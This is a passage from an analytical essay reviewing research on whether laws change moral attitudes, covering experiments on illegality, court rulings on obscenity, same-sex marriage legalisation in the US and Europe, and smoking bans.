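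They also repeated the original finding in the United States. In Texas, approval of selling alcohol to a youth fell by about 0.9 at the legal limit, and approval of an employer's parental leave fell by about as much when it was less than the law requires. The driving laws had weak effects in Texas and no significant effect in Florida. The drinking age is 21 in Texas and 18 in Britain, and approval of selling alcohol drops at the legal age in each place. Young Texans don't mature three years later than young Britons, so the law is even more likely to be the cause of the drop.

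### Illegal acts in invented countries

More recent experiments have asked people directly for their own moral judgements. In *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes four that she and her colleagues ran with 1,053 people in Canada. Participants read about acts such as burning a flag, hunting deer and abandoning a shopping cart, all set in fictitious countries so that opinions about real laws would not interfere. In all four, participants judged an act more wrong, and the person who did it less moral, when the researchers described the act as illegal.

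One of the experiments helps separate disapproval of the act from disapproval of lawbreaking. Participants judged the illegal act more harshly even when they read that the person had broken the law unintentionally. Breaking a law by accident shows no contempt for it, so illegality apparently made the act itself seem worse. Participants judged deliberate lawbreakers most harshly, which suggests that defiance of the law mattered too.

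In another experiment, some participants read that an elected government had made the laws, and others that a totalitarian government had made them without giving citizens any say. The law affected moral judgements in both cases. This counts against the attitudinal theory, because a dictator's decree reveals little about what the public approves of. It also counts against the idea that people follow lawmakers they trust. *Law and moral order* (2018) reports a similar result. Two of its four studies tested whether legal outcomes influenced people more if they considered the legal system legitimate, and found that they did not.

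A more general kind of deference fits the results better. In three of Kara-Yakoubian's four experiments, legality had a larger effect on participants who considered respect for authority a virtue. *Between Law and Conscience*, an earlier version of the research, suggests that people use legality as a mental shortcut when they judge an act. Someone who has learned that illegal acts are usually bad may apply that rule to an imaginary dictatorship without considering whether it holds there.

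The last experiment included the comparison missing from Berkowitz and Walker's. Participants learned whether an act was legal and, in some versions, whether local residents considered it acceptable. Both kinds of information influenced their judgements. Legality mattered most when it agreed with local opinion, for example when an act was illegal and residents also disapproved of it. It had no significant effect when the two conflicted.

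*The influence of the legislative and judicial branches* gives perceived norms a larger role. Its participants judged dubious acts more moral when a legislature permitted them, and court rulings had a similar effect. The researchers concluded that both institutions influence moral judgement by changing what people consider socially acceptable, and that they have less influence when they disagree with each other. But the same participants rated both the morality and the social acceptability of each act. A person who has just decided that something is wrong may assume that others think so too, so it is hard to tell which judgement came first.

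*Law and moral order* also bears on whether laws make forbidden acts seem worse or permitted acts seem better. Participants found questionable conduct more acceptable if the authorities had exonerated the person or closed the case than if they had charged or convicted him. The researchers then compared these judgements with those of people who had heard nothing about a legal outcome. Whether the unfavourable outcomes made the conduct seem worse or the favourable ones made it seem better depended on the issue. There is apparently no general rule that prohibitions change minds more than permissions do.

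### Court rulings in a typing job

In 2010, Daniel Chen and Susan Yeh ran an experiment disguised as paid typing. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 10 cents for each paragraph they copied. According to the appendix to *Shaping Societal Norms*, everyone first copied three paragraphs in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, so that few would quit once the real experiment began. Chen and Yeh assigned the fourth paragraph at random. Some workers copied a report of a progressive ruling on obscenity, such as one that let a gay pornography website keep filming in a house in Miami. Others copied a report of a conservative ruling, such as one that upheld a ban on selling hardcore pornography in North Carolina's adult bookshops. A control group copied a paragraph about jazz. The workers then earned another 50 cents by answering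 questions about sex and morality.

Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, found that workers who had read about progressive rulings expressed more liberal sexual attitudes. Their perceptions of social norms also shifted, but their reports of their own behaviour did not. The survey followed immediately and asked about things the reading could not have changed, such as how many sexual partners a worker had had in the past 12 months. The lack of change in these reports also suggests that the workers did not simply want to appear more liberal, since they might then have exaggerated their sexual experience as well.

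The reports differed in their facts as well as their verdicts. Some workers read that a group of men lived and filmed in the house in Miami, while others read about bikini bars in Florida whose dancers had to stay six feet from customers. Those details may have caused some of the change in attitudes. A better design would have given everyone the same facts and changed only the court's decision.

In *The construction of morals* (2014), Chen and Yeh asked some workers for their own moral standards and paid others to estimate their community's. Both the standards and the estimates became more liberal after progressive rulings, but religious workers became more conservative. An average effect can therefore hide people whose views move away from the ruling.

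### An announcement to a whole country

Bénabou and Tirole noted that after Britain's lockdown of March 2020, more people believed that others approved of social distancing. *How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms* (Galbiati et al., 2021) used daily surveys from around the time of the announcement and found that these beliefs also became more accurate. This supports the attitudinal theory, since the law seems to have corrected a mistake about public opinion. But it also means that much of the approval existed before the law.

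Lane and colleagues caution that other events may shape norms at the same time as a legal change, a concern they also apply to an experiment on the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling. For example, the Prime Minister announced the lockdown in a televised address during a rapidly worsening epidemic that dominated the news. Even people who had not heard that the new rules were legally binding would have had good reason to think that their neighbours now approved of staying apart.

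### From a changed answer to a changed conviction

Most of these experiments measured people's judgements within minutes of telling them about a law. A participant may judge flag-burning more harshly because she has just seen the word "illegal", then return to her old opinion by the evening. Lane and colleagues' results are less open to this objection, because their participants had lived with the drinking age and the speed limit for years. Even so, the stories reminded participants of each limit before they gave a judgement. The results can't show whether people would keep the same opinion if Parliament repealed the law.

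It is also unlikely that participants guessed the purpose of all these studies and answered to please the researchers. Lane and colleagues showed each person only one version of a story, Chen and Yeh's workers thought they were typing for pay, and Kara-Yakoubian found an effect even in an experiment where nobody saw both legal and illegal acts. People may still be reluctant to tell a researcher that they approve of a crime, even if they don't know the study's purpose.

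None of these studies measured moral concern. With the deer-hunting story, for example, the researchers could have asked participants about leaving an injured deer by the roadside, or let them spend some of their own money on protecting deer.

Chen and Yeh's *How do rights revolutions occur?* provides the best evidence here that legal rulings can change attitudes outside an experiment. They studied all American obscenity precedents since 1958, using the fact that federal appeals courts assign judges to cases at random. Democratic judges voted for progressive rulings more often than Republican judges, so whether a court made a progressive ruling depended partly on chance and not only on public opinion. Chen and Yeh found that progressive rulings made sexual attitudes and behaviour more liberal. But these rulings also made it easier to publish and sell sexual material. People may have become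 more liberal because they saw more of this material, even if they never heard about the rulings. That would be a functional effect.

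## Did legalising same-sex marriage change attitudes to gay people?

Legalising same-sex marriage changed most people's own circumstances much less than the obscenity rulings that Chen and Yeh studied. In 2004, Massachusetts became the first American state to legalise it. According to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, another 34 states and Washington, D.C., followed before June 2015, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. The ruling overrode the laws of the remaining 15 states.

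In Gallup polls, 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, 42% in 2004 and 61% in 2016. Support first reached a majority in 2011, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, so most of the rise came before *Obergefell* and cannot be a result of it. State laws may have caused some of the rise, but they may equally have resulted from it. Part of the rise came from younger people replacing older ones. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, argue that opinion moved too fast for this to be the whole explanation, which means many people must have changed their minds.

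Support for same-sex marriage is an opinion about a law, and it can differ from a person's attitude to gay people. A mother may accept *Obergefell* as settled and still be upset when her son brings home a boyfriend. Someone else may be fond of a gay colleague but think that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Some of the studies below measured only views on marriage, while others measured warmth towards gay men and lesbians or agreement that gay people should be free to live as they wish.

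### Before and after *Obergefell*

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied the ruling before and after it happened. In an experiment before the decision, they gave 1,673 people one of two versions of an article about the pending case. One version quoted a fictitious panel of experts who thought the Court was very likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and the other quoted experts who thought this very unlikely. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely gave higher estimates of public support, and also expressed more support themselves for same-sex marriage and for gay people.

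They then followed another 1,063 people through the real decision, with five surveys between March 2015 and late July, four weeks after the ruling. Participants' estimates of public support, and their expectation that it would keep growing, jumped immediately after the ruling. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that the increase was still present weeks later and appeared across political ideologies. Participants' own attitudes did not change. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data, where different people answered before and after the ruling, which avoids the risk that people surveyed five times repeat their answers to seem consistent.

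The prospect of a ruling changed personal attitudes in the experiment, but the ruling itself did not change them in the panel. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard says that people's opinions are tied to their other views, such as their religion, which keep those opinions stable. This helps explain why attitudes change less than perceived norms, but not why the two studies differed, since the people in the experiment had religious views too.

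The studies' designs may explain more. The experiment compared people who expected a favourable ruling with people who expected an unfavourable one, so part of the gap could have come from the second group becoming less supportive. The panel had no such group. It compared its members' answers after the ruling with their answers a few weeks earlier, when many of them probably already expected it. By July 2014, courts had ruled for same-sex couples 29 times in a row. People who were nearly certain of the ruling should have learned little when it came. But this explanation is also incomplete, because perceived norms jumped after the ruling, when by the same reasoning they should have barely moved.

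The experiment and the panel also differed in what people had heard before they answered. Participants in the experiment had just read a short article with one message. Panel members had also heard politicians, clergy and relatives react to the decision, sometimes with hostility. Opposing arguments could cancel a small effect on people's own views without changing their impression that public opinion had shifted. Personal attitudes could also have changed later, since perceived norms can influence them over time and the panel ended after four weeks.

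It is also uncertain whether the Court's decision changed perceived norms by itself. McAdams based his attitudinal theory on legislators who want to be re-elected, but Supreme Court justices hold office for life and have less reason to follow public opinion. Tankard and Paluck suggest that people still see the Court as representing the public. But the ruling set off celebrations across the country, and the White House was lit in rainbow colours that night. Paluck's research group acknowledges in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist) that people may have been responding to the celebrations. The group's later work makes this more likely, because it found that perceived norms moved against the Court after its 2022 abortion decision.

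### Four ways opinion could respond

Flores and Barclay's *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* sets out four possible relationships between marriage law and public attitudes. In a backlash, the law worsens attitudes to gay people. If the law confers legitimacy, it improves them. With polarisation, supporters become more supportive and opponents more hostile, so the average may hardly change. On the consensus view, attitudes produced the law, which has no further effect on them.

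Tankard and Paluck's panel data fit the consensus view best, at least for the first four weeks. Polarisation could also leave average attitudes unchanged, but it would have moved liberals and conservatives further apart, and the panel showed no such divergence.

Flores and Barclay tested the four possibilities with survey data that tracked the same people before and after June 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down part of the Defense of Marriage Act, a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages. Several states introduced same-sex marriage around the same time, and hostility to gay people fell most among their residents. The survey measured feelings towards lesbians and gay men as well as support for marriage, so the change went beyond opinions about the law.

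The study concluded that both consensus and legitimacy applied, with minimal signs of backlash or polarisation. Later researchers often cite it as evidence for legitimacy alone, but its more cautious conclusion was justified because reverse causation could produce the same pattern.

This problem is less serious in Iowa, because its supreme court legalised same-sex marriage when only about one in four Iowans wanted it. The court ruled unanimously in *Varnum v. Brien* on 3 April 2009. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert (2014) had asked a random sample of Iowans for their opinion only days earlier, and they asked the same people again a few days afterwards. No same-sex couple had yet married under the ruling, so nobody could have changed their mind by attending a wedding or by seeing that the policy did no harm. The court's message was therefore the likely cause of any change in opinion.

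Some groups became more supportive. Support rose by 4.4% among people aged 18 to 25 and by 3.4% among people who were not evangelical Christians. Having gay friends or relatives raised it by 6.5%, with other characteristics held constant. Democrats and educated people were also more likely to change their minds, while committed social conservatives did not change theirs, according to Pacific Standard's *If It's Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*.

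These are modest changes in a sample of 503 registered voters. If a tenth of them were aged 18 to 25, a rise of 4.4% in that group would amount to about two people. The survey also had no comparison group outside Iowa, although a general trend in opinion could hardly have produced much change over so few days.

The Iowans who changed their answers mostly belonged to groups that already supported same-sex marriage. This fits Nadler's point that people care about the approval of their own group. A young Democrat who opposed same-sex marriage probably had friends who supported it, and the ruling may have made her opposition harder to defend among them. *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights?* (Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert, 2014) gives this kind of social pressure as one possible cause. Another is that the ruling persuaded people who were already close to accepting same-sex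 marriage. The paper describes the change as one in "expressed attitudes", which leaves open whether people's private opinions changed too.

The second interview included a question about whether Iowa should amend its constitution to overturn the ruling. Respondents who were highly educated, were not evangelical or had gay friends and relatives were far more likely to accept the court's decision even when they disagreed with it. A poll that asked only whether the ruling should stand would have counted these people as supporters, although the court had not persuaded them.

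By November 2013, nearly 50% of Iowans supported same-sex marriage, about twice as many as before the state's ruling. National support had also risen steeply over those years, so the ruling can't have caused the whole increase.

### Looking for a backlash

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for the backlash that some commentators feared if the Supreme Court went too far. They defined backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. Each participant read one of four invented news stories, about a court legalising gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, for comparison, gun control. Participants then reported how warmly they felt towards gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

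The researchers used the real rulings of June 2013 as a second test. They had surveyed more than 2,400 people earlier that month, according to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. In the days after the rulings, they gave the gun-control version to a new sample and compared the answers. Neither test showed a backlash in the general public or among people likely to dislike gay people. Bishin (2016) reports no backlash even among evangelical Christians.

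The comparison between the two Oregon stories is useful because many people believe that courts provoke more anger than elected legislatures. Bishin and colleagues found no backlash to either. But an experiment in which people spend a few minutes reading a news story cannot show whether an effect would last, and their definition of backlash requires a lasting effect. Nor does the lack of a backlash show that the rulings improved anyone's attitude. Both the legitimacy and the consensus views predict no backlash.

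Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) found some evidence of a hostile reaction in Israel, using a survey that was under way there when news of *Obergefell* arrived. Israelis who answered after the news were more negative about homosexuality than those who answered before it, and the difference was greatest among women. The ruling had no legal force in Israel, so a functional effect is very unlikely. If *Obergefell* was the cause, people were reacting to what it stood for, perhaps because they feared that their own country would be next. However, another event in the same weeks could have affected their answers. The economist Brian Wheaton has also reached a contrary estimate for marriage laws, which belongs with the other evidence on backlash.

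Political campaigns over same-sex marriage may worsen attitudes to gay people in a way that the law itself does not. In many American states the public voted on whether to allow or ban same-sex marriage. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* uses surveys of the same people before and after these campaigns. In states where marriage was on the ballot, religious people felt less warmly towards gay people after months of argument about whether gay couples deserved to marry, whichever side won. If a state then legalised same-sex marriage and its residents returned to their usual opinions once the arguments died down, a researcher could easily mistake the recovery for an effect of the law.

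### A million visitors to a website

The psychologist Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analysed a much larger sample, about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to Project Implicit, a website where people can test their own biases. Its best-known test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. If a visitor is slower when gay people share a category with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, this counts as an implicit bias against gay people. Visitors also state their feelings directly, which gives a measure of explicit bias.

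States legalised same-sex marriage in different years, so the researchers could check whether bias in each state changed when its own law did. Both kinds of bias were already falling before legalisation. Afterwards they fell "at roughly double the rate", according to Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*. But in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before *Obergefell*, bias increased after the ruling.

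A million responses make chance an unlikely explanation, but the sample may still be unrepresentative because people choose to visit the website, and different people visit each year. If more gay residents and their friends became curious about the test after a state legalised same-sex marriage, average bias in that state's results would fall even if none of its residents had changed their attitudes. In 15 other states, anger about *Obergefell* might attract different visitors and have the opposite effect. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the same people before and after the law, as Kreitzer and colleagues did with their much smaller sample.

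An implicit score is a poor guide to what a person would say about right and wrong. *Systemic racism*, a review of research on race, reports only a small positive correlation between people's stated racial attitudes and their implicit ones. Ofosu and colleagues' finding is stronger because the implicit and explicit results agree, though both came from the same volunteers.

A change in the rate of decline may also have a cause other than the law. Suppose that national television programmes doubled the rate at which bias fell in every state in 2012, from one point a year to two. A state that legalised same-sex marriage that year would show the same doubling even if its law had no effect. The doubling is good evidence that the law had an effect only if bias fell more slowly over the same years in states that had not legalised.

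The rate of change can also mislead researchers if they ignore the level. *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias* used Project Implicit data on race from the year of the Black Lives Matter protests. Implicit bias had been falling slowly, dropped suddenly when the protests began, and then drifted upwards. A researcher who looked only at the direction of the trend might conclude that the protests had made people more biased, despite the initial drop.

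Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, has suggested that the 15 remaining states had not reached a tipping point at which most people would accept the federal ruling. Courthouse News reports that the researchers also suggested people may resist a law they see as "imposed upon the local culture". McAdams's attitudinal theory would lead to a similar prediction, since a federal ruling reveals little about opinion in any one state.

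But local approval doesn't neatly separate the two groups of states. Iowa legalised same-sex marriage early, through a court ruling that most Iowans opposed. Sansone's *Pink Work* (2018) also found that same-sex marriage improved employment for gay people, and that the effect was no different where courts had imposed it. That study measured employment rather than attitudes, but it doesn't support the idea that people reject a law because judges made it. The increase in bias after June 2015 also coincided with a bitter presidential campaign. The 15 states were among the more conservative, so their residents might have reacted to the campaign differently from people elsewhere whatever the Court had decided.

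Hehman accepted in a statement from McGill University (2019) that attitudes and laws may have influenced each other.

Gay people's accounts suggest they noticed an improvement. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* (Drabble, Wootton and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 59 studies of gay, lesbian and bisexual adults, 43 of them from the United States. Participants associated equal marriage rights with greater social acceptance and less stigma, whether or not they were in a relationship, although they still experienced stigma from families and communities. These studies measured a perceived norm, meaning how gay people thought others saw them. In studies that compared states with and without marriage rights, the states with them may already have been more welcoming before legalisation.

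### The European evidence

European countries changed their laws at different times, so researchers can compare them. *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* (Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses the European Social Survey, which asked more than 325,000 people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2016 whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. This question measures attitudes to gay people more directly than a question about marriage does, though someone who believes in leaving others alone could agree and still think homosexuality is wrong.

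The researchers compared answers before and after a country first legally recognised same-sex couples, through marriage or civil partnership. Thirteen countries did so during the period, counting the four nations of the United Kingdom separately. Only Spain began with marriage, so the study is mostly about civil partnerships. They tried to estimate the effects of marriage and partnership separately but did not have enough data.

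Their estimate depended heavily on what they allowed for.

| What the comparison allowed for | Estimated effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +40 points |
| Characteristics of respondents and countries, and other gay-rights laws | +9.8 points |
| The above, plus permanent differences between countries and changes common to all of them | +0.3 points |
| All of the above, plus a separate straight-line trend for each country | +3.5 points |

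The first estimate mainly reflects the tendency of tolerant countries to pass tolerant laws. Aksoy and colleagues argue that some earlier European studies, which compared countries in roughly this way, greatly exaggerated the influence of law. The third estimate, from an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, is 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers preferred the fourth. They reasoned that opinion was already changing at a different pace in each country, so they fitted a straight line to each country's answers and looked for a departure from it when the law passed.

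The estimate could grow from 0.3 to 3.5 points in this way only if agreement in the countries with new laws would otherwise have risen more slowly than elsewhere. This is plausible because about 80% of respondents in countries that recognised same-sex couples by 2016 agreed with the statement over the whole period, which left less room for an increase. But opinion rarely moves in a straight line for 14 years, and without the assumption that it did, the estimate is close to zero.

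Agreement across Europe rose by about ten points over the period, and the researchers say that legal recognition can explain 35% of this rise, or about 3.5 points. That share is too high, because the 3.5 points apply only to countries that introduced recognition during those years, and most countries in the survey did not.

### Earlier trends and a short-lived effect

Aksoy and colleagues also estimated the difference for each year around the law, using the year before the law and the period at least four years before it as the baseline.

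| Time of survey | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|
| 3 years before the law | −1.2 points |
| 2 years before | −4.3 points |
| Year of the law | +2.7 points |
| 1 year after | +3.5 points |
| 2 years after | +2.8 points |
| 3 years after | +0.7 points |
| 4 or more years after | +1.4 points |

If countries had been following their usual trends before the law, the first two figures should be close to zero. But the fall of 4.3 points two years before the law is statistically significant, which casts doubt on the assumption of parallel trends. The problem disappeared when the researchers changed the baseline years, and they judged their tests inconclusive.

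The fall may have come from the public argument that preceded the law, like the loss of warmth during American ballot campaigns. If so, it lowered the "before" average and made the overall estimate of 3.5 points too large. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because agreement had already recovered by the year before the law and then rose a few points above that level.

Most of the gain disappeared within three years. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that the law may have influenced people mainly while it was in the news, though they note that the yearly figures are imprecise. Contact with gay couples doesn't explain this pattern well, because more couples registered partnerships every year, so the effect should have grown. Rationalisation doesn't explain it well either, because the law was still in force when the gain faded.

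This kind of study can also overestimate a law's effect if the effect fades. Suppose each law raises agreement by 3 points for two years and then has no effect. Spain legalised same-sex marriage in 2005, and Switzerland's partnership law took effect in 2007. Between 2006 and 2008, agreement would rise by 3 points in Switzerland because of its new law and fall by 3 points in Spain as the effect of its older law wore off. A researcher who used Spain as the comparison would calculate an effect of 3 − (−3) = 6 points, twice the true figure.

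Aksoy and colleagues used a method that includes some comparisons of this sort. Econometricians have since developed estimators that avoid them by comparing each country only with countries that have not yet passed a law. Those estimators would be especially useful here because the study's results suggest that the effect fades.

Aksoy and colleagues also checked whether recognition changed answers to unrelated questions. If a country had just become more liberal generally, people should also have become more positive about immigrants. They found no clear sign of this. Their estimate for the belief that immigration enriches cultural life was −3.2 points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.1 points. Some other tests were too imprecise to be informative. On support for laws against ethnic discrimination at work, the standard error was about 25 points, so the test could have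 missed an effect many times larger than the 3.5 points under investigation.

### Who changed their minds in Europe?

In Iowa, the people who became more supportive were mostly young, secular or already acquainted with gay people. Aksoy and colleagues found almost the reverse. The effect was 3.6 points in countries with less equality between men and women, and a non-significant 0.8 points in more equal ones. Within the less equal countries, agreement rose by 4.4 points among religious people and hardly at all among the non-religious, and by 4.6 points in rural areas compared with 1 point in towns and cities.

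One reason may be that the questions were not equally easy to agree with. A religious Iowan had to support same-sex marriage to count as having changed, whereas a religious villager in Ireland had only to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Many conservative people could agree with that while still being far from supporting same-sex marriage. Among non-religious Europeans in the less equal countries, agreement could not rise much because it started at 80%.

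Redman's *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* also covers countries outside Europe, and its result is closer to the one from Iowa. It found that partnership laws improved attitudes only among people who were already generally supportive of homosexuality. If that is right, these laws do little to create sympathy among other people. The disagreement with Aksoy and colleagues matters to reformers because they already have the support of sympathetic people and need to persuade the rest.

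The form of recognition may matter too. In *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians* (2018), Abou-Chadi and Finnigan argue that a civil partnership creates a separate group with new benefits of its own, whereas marriage includes gay couples in an institution that straight couples already use. They expected marriage laws to improve attitudes much more than partnership laws, because marriage signals equal standing more clearly and makes the groups seem less different. They found that attitudes improved significantly after European countries legalised same-sex marriage.

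This is an expressive explanation, and a good one to test, because a partnership can carry nearly the same legal rights as a marriage. If two laws give couples the same pension and inheritance rights but only the one called marriage changes public attitudes, those rights can't be the reason. The name could still have indirect effects, for example if more couples hold large weddings when the law calls them married. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Aksoy and colleagues' results. Twelve of their 13 countries introduced partnerships first, so if partnerships do little for public attitudes, the 3.5-point change in their study needs another explanation.

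### The decline in Republican support

American support for same-sex marriage reached 71% in 2022 and 2023 and has since fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports 65% support in a May 2026 poll. Most of the fall has been among Republicans.

| Support for legal same-sex marriage | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Democrats | 87% | 88% | 87% |
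| Independents | 73% | 76% | 67% |
| Republicans | 55% | 41% | 37% |

Republicans' moral acceptance of gay relationships has fallen along with their support for legal same-sex marriage. Between 2022 and 2026, the share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 56% to 35%, about where it stood between 2005 and 2014.

*Obergefell* was in force throughout this decline, so any improvement the ruling made in Republican attitudes was not permanent. This is evidence against the idea that a law can permanently change public morality, and it is consistent with the short-lived effect in the European data.

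The decline in Republican support is unlikely to be a delayed backlash against *Obergefell*. Support grew after the ruling and peaked six to seven years later, so a more recent cause is more likely. Gallup points out that the decline coincided with a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programmes. Republicans may have taken their opinions on gay rights from those leaders, as some Iowans may have taken theirs from a court. The party's membership may also have changed. Gallup interviews a new sample each year, so if supporters of same-sex marriage stopped calling themselves Republicans, support within the party would fall without anyone changing their mind. But people leaving the party would not by itself lower support in the whole population, which has fallen by six points.

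Rationalisation is another possible explanation, because *Obergefell* began to look less permanent in 2022. That June, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court should reconsider the ruling, and Republican legislators in several states later introduced resolutions asking the Court to overturn it. Opponents who had resigned themselves to same-sex marriage then had a reason to start objecting again. However, the timing is equally consistent with the influence of party leaders. A survey could help to separate the two explanations by asking Republicans how likely they think the ruling is to survive. If rationalisation is the cause, support should have fallen most among those who expect the Court to overturn it.

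None of this shows what Republicans would think if *Obergefell* had gone the other way. Their support might then be lower than 37%, which would mean the ruling is still having an effect. Before 2015, researchers could compare states that had legalised same-sex marriage with states that had not. Since then every state has been under the same ruling, so that comparison is no longer possible.

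## Did smoking bans change views of smoking or only of the bans?

Smoking bans changed daily life for far more people than marriage laws did, including almost everyone who ate out, went to a pub or worked indoors. In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs, and other countries soon followed. Researchers interviewed people before and after several of these bans and usually found that support for the bans had grown, often most among smokers.

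Support for a smoking ban, like support for legal same-sex marriage, is an opinion about a rule. It differs from the social acceptability of smoking, which is a perceived norm, and from moral disapproval of smokers, which is a personal attitude. A smoker may come to like a restaurant ban because her clothes no longer smell after dinner, without thinking that smokers do anything wrong.

### Support among French and Irish smokers

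France banned smoking in workplaces, stations, hospitals and schools in February 2007, and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (2013), Fong, Craig and colleagues interviewed about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers just before the first ban, then again in late 2008 and late 2012. They re-interviewed as many of the same people as they could and replaced those who dropped out. The survey is part of the International Tobacco Control project, which runs similar ones in more than 20 countries.

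| Share in favour of a smoking ban | Before the law | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces: smokers | 41.5% | 54.3% | 68.5% |
| Workplaces: non-smokers | 52.9% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
| Restaurants: smokers | 52.8% | 77.4% | 87.9% |
| Bars: smokers | 29.1% | 61.0% | 77.3% |
| Football stands: smokers | 56.0% | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| Outdoor eating areas: smokers | not asked | 36.6% | 35.4% |

Every figure in the table measures opinion about where people should be allowed to smoke. The researchers still counted people as smokers if they had quit since joining the survey, and by 2012 these former smokers made up about a sixth of the group. Including them cannot explain the increase, because even if they all wanted smoke-free workplaces, roughly 62% of the people who still smoked must have wanted them too, compared with 41.5% at the start.

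The study had no comparison country, so support might have grown without the law. The government also ran media campaigns about second-hand smoke before each stage, and these may have persuaded some people.

If the law had taught people that smoking near others is wrong, they might also have wanted restrictions where smoking was still allowed. Support for a ban in outdoor eating areas did not grow among smokers or non-smokers between 2008 and 2012. But smoke disperses outdoors, so someone could consistently think smoking near others is wrong in an office but harmless on a terrace.

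People's rules for their own homes are better evidence of their views, because the law did not apply there. The share of smokers who never allowed smoking at home rose from 23.2% before the law to 37.2% in 2012, and the share of non-smokers from 43.7% to 61.4%. People were therefore doing more than obeying the law, but the change may still have been one of habit rather than moral attitude, since a smoker used to stepping outside at work may find it easy to do the same at home. Most of the increase among smokers also came after 2008, by which time influences other than the law had had years to take effect.

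For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed 769 smokers in Ireland and a comparison group of 416 in the United Kingdom, where smoking in pubs was still legal. They interviewed both groups shortly before the Irish ban and again eight to nine months after it began. Irish smokers' support for a total ban rose from 43% to 67% for workplaces, from 45% to 77% for restaurants and from 13% to 46% for pubs.

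A background trend is unlikely to have produced increases of 24 to 33 points in one year. Gallup's *More Smokers Feeling Harassed by Smoking Bans* (2007) reports that support for a total workplace ban in the United States took 20 years to rise by 27 points. Reverse causation is also unlikely to explain the Irish result for pubs, because so few smokers wanted that ban beforehand. However, British smokers had neither the law nor the clean air it brought, so comparing them with Irish smokers can't show which of the two mattered.

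Smokers do not always come to support smoking bans. *Public responses to a comprehensive smoking ban* reports surveys of about 1,600 people before a ban and as many after it, in which strong majorities of smokers were opposed. Those who seemed to spend the most in bars and clubs were the most likely to object.

### Do people think worse of smokers?

Gallup's American polls include questions about smokers as well as about bans, and the answers changed by very different amounts.

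| Share of Americans who | 1994 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| want a total smoking ban in restaurants | 38% | 54% |
| are unsympathetic towards smokers | 32% | 37% |
| think smoking should be completely illegal | 11% | 12% |
| think second-hand smoke is very harmful to adults | 36% | 56% |

The question about sympathy comes close to measuring moral disapproval. Respondents could say they were unsympathetic because smokers keep smoking despite knowing they harm themselves and others, or sympathetic because smokers are addicted and find it hard to stop. Over 13 years in which many states and cities restricted smoking, the unsympathetic share rose by only five points, four of them before 1997. Most Americans who came to favour restaurant bans apparently did so without condemning smokers.

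New information about harm may have increased support for the bans at first. But support for a restaurant ban rose from 40% in 1999 to 54% in 2007, while the share of people who considered second-hand smoke very harmful hardly changed after reaching 55% in 1997. Something else must explain the later increase in support.

In *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion* (2013), the political scientist Julianna Pacheco used the fact that states banned smoking in restaurants in different years to study whether the bans changed attitudes. After a ban, people felt more antipathy toward smokers and believed that second-hand smoke was more harmful. Of the studies of real bans described here, hers comes closest to showing that a law changed moral attitudes to smokers.

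Her result is compatible with Gallup's if the bans had a small effect, or if something else, such as a better understanding of addiction, made people more sympathetic over the same years. Antipathy also need not be moral. A woman may dislike smokers more after a ban because they now gather in a doorway she uses. Or, like the landlord who learned about lead paint, she may condemn smoking near waiters only because she learned from the ban that it harms them.

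Pacheco also found that people who had lived with a ban for a long time were more supportive of further restrictions in public places. An effect that grows over the years is easier to explain if people learn from living with the ban, or slowly get used to not seeing cigarettes indoors, than if they are reacting to a single announcement.

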